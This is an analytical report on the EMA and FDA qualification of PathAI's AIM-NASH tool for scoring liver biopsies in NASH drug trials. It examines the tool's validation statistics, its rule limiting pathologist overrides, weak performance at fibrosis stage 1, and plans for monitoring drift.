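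The overlays do not show why an image network labelled a cell as ballooned, or how a graph network weighed hundreds of marked areas to reach a score of 1 and not 2. A pathologist could agree with every mark on the slide and still be unable to trace the score. AIM-NASH therefore resembles the models built on named concepts that can serve as transparent alternatives to a black box, but its final step is also opaque.

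### Weighted kappa and the 0.1 margin

Most of the validation measured agreement with an expert panel, using a statistic called weighted kappa. Its value is 1 when two sets of scores match completely and about 0 when they match no better than chance. In the version PathAI used, a two-stage disagreement counts twice as much as a one-stage disagreement.

PathAI published the full comparison for fibrosis in the largest study. The rows show the stage that pathologists recorded with the tool's help, and the columns show the panel's stage.

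| Stage with tool | Panel: 0 | Panel: 1 | Panel: 2 | Panel: 3 | Panel: 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 34 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 52 |
| 1 | 1 | 59 | 70 | 6 | 0 | 136 |
| 2 | 1 | 62 | 177 | 55 | 1 | 296 |
| 3 | 0 | 15 | 128 | 444 | 61 | 648 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 54 | 242 | 297 |
| Total | 12 | 170 | 384 | 559 | 304 | 1,429 |

The two sets of scores matched for 932 of the 1,429 biopsies, differed by one stage for 465 and by two stages for 32. That makes 465 + 2 × 32 = 529 stages of disagreement, or 0.37 per biopsy. If someone shuffled the assisted scores among the biopsies at random, the average disagreement would be 1.07 stages. So:

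weighted kappa = 1 − 0.37 / 1.07 ≈ 0.65

PathAI calculated the same statistic for unaided pathologists and compared the two. The tool counted as non-inferior if the whole 95% interval for the difference lay above −0.1, and as superior if it lay above zero.

PathAI gave two reasons for choosing 0.1. Researchers usually describe kappa in bands 0.2 wide, such as "moderate" or "strong", and 0.1 is half a band. Expert pathologists also differ among themselves by about that much. EMA had accepted this reasoning in its earlier advice. The margin is still fairly generous, because on the biopsies in the table, a drop of 0.1 would mean about 153 more one-stage disagreements, or one for every nine or ten biopsies.

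#### A confusion over two kinds of kappa

Earlier studies by a network of liver pathologists had reported kappas of 0.75 to 0.84 for fibrosis, well above 0.65, and the EMA asked PathAI to explain the difference. PathAI first answered that those studies had used the same formula. In January 2024 PathAI corrected this after the network said it had used another version of the formula, which tends to give higher values.

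That version squares the disagreements, so a two-stage difference counts four times as much as a one-stage difference. Applied to the table above, it gives a kappa of 0.79, which is within the range of the earlier studies. Much of the apparent gap may therefore come from the formula. The final opinion still contains PathAI's original answer, but the error makes the tool look worse than it is, so it does not undermine the decision to accept the tool.

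### The validation studies

The table lists the main steps after training. "Panel" means two expert pathologists, with a third to settle disagreements.

| Step | Criterion | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out test, 250 cases | Agreement with an expert consensus at most 0.1 below that between pairs of experts | Met for all four scores |
| Tool alone, 607 samples | Agreement with the panel at most 0.1 below that of unaided pathologists | Met for all four; superior for ballooning |
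| Rescanning at one site, about 150 cases | Same score in more than 85% of cases | Met for all four |
| Rescanning at three sites, about 150 cases | Same score in more than 85% of cases | Met for ballooning only |
| Overlays, 160 image frames per feature | Success rate above 85% | Missed for ballooning |
| Pathologist with tool, 1,501 cases | Agreement with the panel at most 0.1 below that of unaided pathologists | Met for all four; superior for inflammation and ballooning |

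Before the held-out test, PathAI tested the tool on an internal set of 632 cases. In its summary, EMA describes the criteria for that internal test as predefined, but it later notes in the opinion that PathAI had not documented them beforehand. PathAI also changed the algorithm from version 1.0.0 to 1.1.0 during the held-out test and did not repeat the test because it judged the change low-risk. This would be a serious weakness without the later studies, which used new slides.

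#### The tool alone

In the study of 607 samples from three trials, the tool agreed with the panel on ballooning much better than unaided pathologists did, by 0.168. On steatosis, its agreement was 0.045 lower than theirs, with an interval from −0.095 to 0.006, so it only just stayed within the margin.

The rescanning tests show that a frozen model can still give different results because scans of the same slide vary. When PathAI ran the software five times on the same images, the scores never changed. When one site scanned the same slides on three different days, the scores matched in 93% to 96% of cases. When three sites scanned them, each with its own scanner and operator, agreement fell to 87% for fibrosis and 85% for inflammation. This is still far better than the agreement between two pathologists, but all the sites used the same scanner model, so EMA had good reason to limit the context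 of use to that scanner model.

#### The overlays

In the overlay study, three pathologists looked at small frames of tissue and judged whether the overlay had missed or wrongly marked anything important. For ballooning, the overlay succeeded in 87% of the frames where a pathologist saw the feature, but the lower bound of the confidence interval was 83.3%, below the required 85%. The success rate was 96% and 94% for two of the pathologists and 72% for the third, who had counted a group of cells as ballooned that neither the others nor the tool recognised.

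The EMA acknowledged that the study had formally failed, but accepted the overlays because ballooning is hard to judge and a pathologist also examines the slide. Of the frames in which at least one of the three pathologists saw ballooning, all three saw it in only 55%.

The study may also have been slightly too easy. PathAI used the tool's own heat maps to find candidate frames, which could have left out tissue where the networks missed a feature. A pathologist then chose among the candidates without seeing the overlays, which only partly solves this problem. The study also did not test whether the overlays help reviewers catch wrong scores. Pathologists in the largest study rated the overlays useful or very useful between 35% and 44% of the time, depending on the feature, and were mostly neutral otherwise.

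#### The pathologist with the tool

The largest study tested the whole workflow on biopsies from three trials. Six pathologists worked with the tool and eight read slides without it. PathAI also calculated results for the tool alone, so the opinion contains the three sets of results an assessor needs to evaluate human review. The table shows agreement with the panel, measured by weighted kappa.

| Score | Unaided pathologists | Tool alone | Pathologist with tool |
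|---|---|---|---|
| Steatosis | 0.674 | 0.675 | 0.677 |
| Lobular inflammation | 0.297 | 0.416 | 0.419 |
| Ballooning | 0.414 | 0.562 | 0.563 |
| Fibrosis | 0.645 | 0.636 | 0.653 |

The tool clearly helps with inflammation and ballooning, the two features on which pathologists agree least. It makes almost no difference for steatosis and fibrosis. A pathologist's review adds at most 0.003 to the scores for inflammation, ballooning and steatosis, and 0.017 to the score for fibrosis, so nearly all the improvement comes from the networks.

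Comparing the tool with individual pathologists was not entirely fair, because in a trial it would replace a panel. After EMA raised this, PathAI compared the tool with the combined scores of three unaided readers. The tool did slightly worse but stayed within the margin. When EMA announced the decision, it nevertheless said that the tool with one pathologist gives less variable results than a consensus of three. The opinion contains much stronger evidence of lower variability in comparison with individual readers than with panels.

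None of these studies compared AIM-NASH with a transparent model, such as a formula that turns the area of scar tissue into a fibrosis stage. PathAI had planned the work and submitted its results before the EMA published even a draft of its reflection paper. The opinion cites the reflection paper when it describes the risk of declining performance, but does not apply the paper's condition that a black box is acceptable only if transparent models are unsatisfactory. The alternative to AIM-NASH was a group of pathologists who often disagree. The EMA may require a comparison with a transparent model from a company that applies now.

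### What the reviewer may change

The context of use gives the pathologist "an active role", which is to accept or reject each score. The EMA itself proposed this wording, but the detailed workflow is much more restrictive.

The pathologist first checks that the sample is good enough and looks for signs of other disease, then reviews the tool's four scores. If the pathologist's score differs from the tool's by no more than one point, the tool's score stands. If the two scores differ by two or more points, the slide goes to a second pathologist. If the pathologists cannot agree, the first pathologist's score is final.

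The EMA's *DRAFT Qualification opinion for Artificial Intelligence-Based Measurement of Non-alcoholic Steatohepatitis Histology* (2024) already contained the two-point rule, but said only that the pathologist signs off the scores if they are acceptable. The final text defines acceptable as "within +/- 1 point per individual feature". PathAI's answers are equally clear that readers may change a score only if they disagree by more than one point. Its marketing piece *More Signal, Less Noise*, however, describes a workflow that preserves clinicians' ability to override the algorithm's outputs, although they can do so only for large disagreements, poor samples and other findings.

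#### Why the limit exists

If pathologists could adjust scores by a point, they would bring back the personal habits that the tool is meant to remove. A pathologist who tends to see more ballooning than colleagues do would raise the score on many slides, and the trial's results would again depend on who read them.

The limit does make results more consistent. When several pathologists reviewed the same slides with the tool, the kappa between pairs was at least 0.906 for every feature, compared with −0.047 to 0.735 between unaided pathologists. But the rule itself produces most of this agreement. Two pathologists who disagree about a slide will both sign off the tool's score as long as each is within a point of it. The high kappas therefore show that the workflow is consistent, but not that the pathologists agree about the tissue or that the score is right.

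Pathologists disagreed with the tool by one point in 15% to 22% of cases, depending on the feature. They disagreed by two points in 0.27% of cases for steatosis and 1.83% for fibrosis. They had seen the tool's score before giving their own opinion, so automation bias may have lowered these figures.

#### The EMA's concern

The EMA worried that a trial would mix two kinds of measurement, because the tool would in effect score most slides and two people would score the rejected ones. It advised drug companies to plan sensitivity analyses, which repeat the main analysis under different assumptions. A company would calculate the drug's effect once with the tool's scores for the rejected slides and once with the human scores, to see whether the result changes.

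This analysis is sensible but covers few slides. Suppose a trial has 400 patients with two biopsies each. If pathologists reject 1.83% of the fibrosis scores, as in PathAI's study, the analysis would cover about 15 of the 800 slides. One-point disagreements would affect 120 to 176. The analysis would be more informative if it used the pathologist's own score for those slides too. PathAI plans to track how often these disagreements occur, so companies could probably collect the data.

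One-point disagreements matter because a patient can count as a responder if their fibrosis improves by one stage. If a drug changed the look of scar tissue in a way that made the tool score it one stage too low, a pathologist might notice the error on every slide but be unable to correct any of the scores. The pathologist could report the pattern to the company, but the workflow does not provide for this.

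### The weak spot at fibrosis stage 1

The EMA asked PathAI to break down the fibrosis results by stage, which revealed a problem that didn't show in the overall kappa. The table shows how often each group of readers gave the same stage as the panel.

| Panel's stage | Biopsies | Pathologist with tool | Unaided pathologists |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 83.3% | 60.7% |
| 1 | 170 | 34.7% | 60.0% |
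| 2 | 384 | 46.1% | 49.3% |
| 3 | 559 | 79.4% | 66.7% |
| 4 | 304 | 79.6% | 74.9% |

Of the 170 biopsies that the panel placed in stage 1, pathologists using the tool placed 59 in the same stage, 62 in stage 2, 34 in stage 0 and 15 in stage 3. They were therefore slightly more likely to place a stage 1 biopsy in stage 2 than in stage 1. They did better at stage 3, but they also used that stage too often, for 648 biopsies compared with the panel's 559.

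PathAI argued that overall agreement is a better measure, and by that measure the tool looks better than unaided readers at stage 1 (86.8% versus 83.7%). But overall agreement also counts every biopsy that both the reader and the panel placed in another stage. A reader who never chose stage 1 would score 88.1%, because 1,259 of the 1,429 biopsies belong to other stages.

A secondary analysis supports the same conclusion. When PathAI tested whether readers could separate stages 0 and 1 from the rest, the kappa was 0.497 with the tool and 0.539 without it. The lower bound of the interval for the difference was −0.129, so the tool missed the 0.1 margin.

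#### Errors that review could not correct

Across all stages, the assisted readers disagreed with the panel on 497 biopsies, 465 of them (94%) by a single stage. Except on the few slides that went to a second reader, a pathologist who saw exactly what the panel saw could not have changed the score in these one-stage cases. The rule allowed the pathologist to reject scores that were two stages off, but 32 such differences remained after review.

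The reviewer's expertise therefore offers little protection at stage 1. Of the 111 stage 1 biopsies whose scores did not match the panel's, 96 were off by one stage. Unaided pathologists matched the panel on 60% of stage 1 biopsies, so without the limit, some reviewers would probably have corrected a good number of these scores. They would also have changed some correct scores elsewhere. No published trial has tested the same tool without the limit to show which effect is larger.

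#### Is the panel right?

Two experts on the panel can agree on a wrong stage, and another panel might have classified some of the 170 biopsies differently. In a separate study that the EMA cites, two panels of three experts agreed on fibrosis with a kappa of only 0.71. Some of the 465 disagreements must be cases where the tool was right or the tissue lies between two stages.

Errors by the panel do not easily explain the gap at stage 1, because the unaided readers did much better than the tool when PathAI compared them with the same panel. The panel and the unaided readers may share a habit that the tool lacks, but the training data is a simpler explanation. Stage 1 made up 13% of the slides used to train the fibrosis scoring network, while stages 3 and 4 together made up 68%. PathAI gave extra weight to the rare stages during training, but this may not have been enough.

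The EMA called it debatable whether the result was systematic or due to chance. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because the gap was 25.3 percentage points, with an interval from 18.0 to 33.6.

#### Who would enter a trial

PathAI pointed out that the tool would not change the number of patients with stage 2 or 3 fibrosis, the usual requirement for enrolment. The panel found 943 such patients and the assisted readers found 944, but only 804 were in both groups. The panel would therefore turn away 140 of the patients whom the assisted readers would admit on fibrosis stage, or about 15%. It judged 77 of those 140 to have stage 1 fibrosis.

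The agreed context of use does not exclude stage 1. The EMA accepted the weakness there and asked for more evidence about its consequences, rather than limiting the tool to trials in more advanced disease. It did exclude using the tool to decide whether a patient has progressed to cirrhosis when that is a trial's final endpoint, because PathAI had not designed its studies to test that use.

### The effect on trial results

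The EMA asked whether staging errors would change the number of patients who appear to respond to treatment. For 353 patients in two finished trials, PathAI compared a biopsy from the start of the trial with one from later in the trial. It counted any reduction in fibrosis stage as a response.

| | Panel | Pathologist with tool | Unaided pathologists, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both trials | 21.2% | 24.4% | 24.4% |
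| FALCON 2, patients with cirrhosis | 19.8% | 24.6% | 20.4% |
| REGENERATE, mostly stages 2 and 3 | 22.0% | 24.3% | 28.6% |

PathAI concluded that the differences in staging had no noticeable impact on response rates. The overall rates are close, but the assisted readers and the panel agreed in only 77.7% of cases on whether the patient had responded. From these figures, one can estimate that the assisted readers detected about 55% of the panel's responders and wrongly counted about 16% of the non-responders as responders.

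Errors like these can hide much of a drug's effect while barely changing the overall response rate. Suppose 30% of patients on a drug truly respond, and 15% on placebo. With those error rates, the trial would report about 28% and 22%. The average across both groups would rise only from 22.5% to about 25%, but the difference between them would shrink from 15 points to 6. Unaided pathologists agreed with the panel in 79.2% of cases, so their readings would shrink the difference nearly as much. The true reduction is probably smaller for both the tool and the pathologists, because the calculation treats the panel as always right.

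PathAI's analysis could not show whether the tool changes the measured effect of a drug, because it combined patients on the drug with patients on placebo. It also included only patients whom other readers had already enrolled, so most of the stage 1 patients whom the tool would newly admit were missing.

#### Finished trials scored again

Better evidence on this point comes from five trials that PathAI scored again with the tool alone, without a pathologist:

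- In FALCON 1, a phase 2 trial of pegbelfermin, the difference from placebo was statistically significant with the tool but not with the original readings.
- In a phase 2 trial of resmetirom, 41% of treated patients and 19% of those on placebo improved by at least two activity points according to the tool. The central reader had found 56% and 26%. Both differences were significant.
- In a phase 2 trial of semaglutide without cirrhosis, the tool showed a clearer increase in effect with dose, but smaller effects at the lower doses.
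- In a semaglutide trial in cirrhosis, response rates for fat, inflammation and ballooning fell in both groups, and the conclusions stayed the same.
- In the phase 3 trial of resmetirom, response rates were somewhat lower in all groups and the drug still worked.

The EMA found these results reassuring because the changes went in both directions, and it saw no sign of systematic bias. That is reasonable evidence against a large bias in favour of drugs. But the FALCON 1 result shows that the tool could turn a failed trial into a successful one. This could happen because the drug works and the tool measures its effect more precisely, or because the drug does not work and the tool is biased. Only other evidence, such as whether patients later develop liver failure, could settle which explanation is right.

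The agency also noticed that the phase 3 analysis included fewer than 800 of the 966 patients and that nobody had explained how PathAI selected the slides.

### Monitoring and changes after the decision

PathAI had few biopsies at the mild end of the scale. The panel placed only 12 of the 1,429 biopsies in fibrosis stage 0, and fewer than 1% of cases had no inflammation. Companies already enrol some patients with milder disease, and the EMA asked how PathAI would check the tool's performance in these patients.

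PathAI promised to collect biopsies at all score levels from future trials and compare the tool's scores with those of an expert panel. It will gather extra cases with fibrosis stage 0 or 1 or with no inflammation, and will track how often pathologists disagree with the tool by one or two points. The plan depends on agreements with the drug companies that own the data. PathAI also promised to investigate "significant shifts", but did not say how large a shift must be or how many mild cases it would collect.

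All the validation readings came from the United States, so EMA also recommended including pathologists from other regions in any further studies.

The qualification applies only to the frozen version of the tool. The EMA has no procedure for amending a qualification opinion, so every change must be included in the marketing application of each drug whose trials used the tool. A major change, such as training on a substantial amount of new data, may require a new qualification. PathAI had already made three changes that it classed as low-risk, partly on the basis of tests on a limited number of slides. The EMA agreed with that classification but pointed out that small changes can add up.

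The EMA thought PathAI's change procedure did not properly address drift, and advised PathAI to set a performance threshold below which it would retrain the model. The agency admitted that no established method exists for managing drift and called its solution pragmatic. Much of the burden falls on the drug company, which has to document the performance of a model it did not build and may not be able to inspect.

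### The FDA's qualification

The FDA qualified AIM-NASH as its first AI drug development tool on 8 December 2025. PathAI had first met with the agency about the tool in January 2020. FDA (2025) describes the results more cautiously than the EMA's announcement does, stating that pathologists using the tool agreed with an expert consensus about as well as individual pathologists did without it.

The FDA also emphasises that pathologists are "fully responsible for final interpretation" and review the whole slide before they accept or reject a score. It does not mention the two-point threshold in its announcement. If the same workflow applies in American trials, pathologists will be responsible for scores they cannot change, even when they believe those scores are one point wrong.

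Neither decision allows hospitals to use the tool on their own patients. PathAI's user manual, *AIM-NASH Algorithm for Artificial Intelligence-Based Measurement of Non-Alcoholic Steatohepatitis Histology* (2023), restricts the tool to research and rules out diagnostic use. The EMA's opinion also does not change any requirements under European device law and the AI Act.
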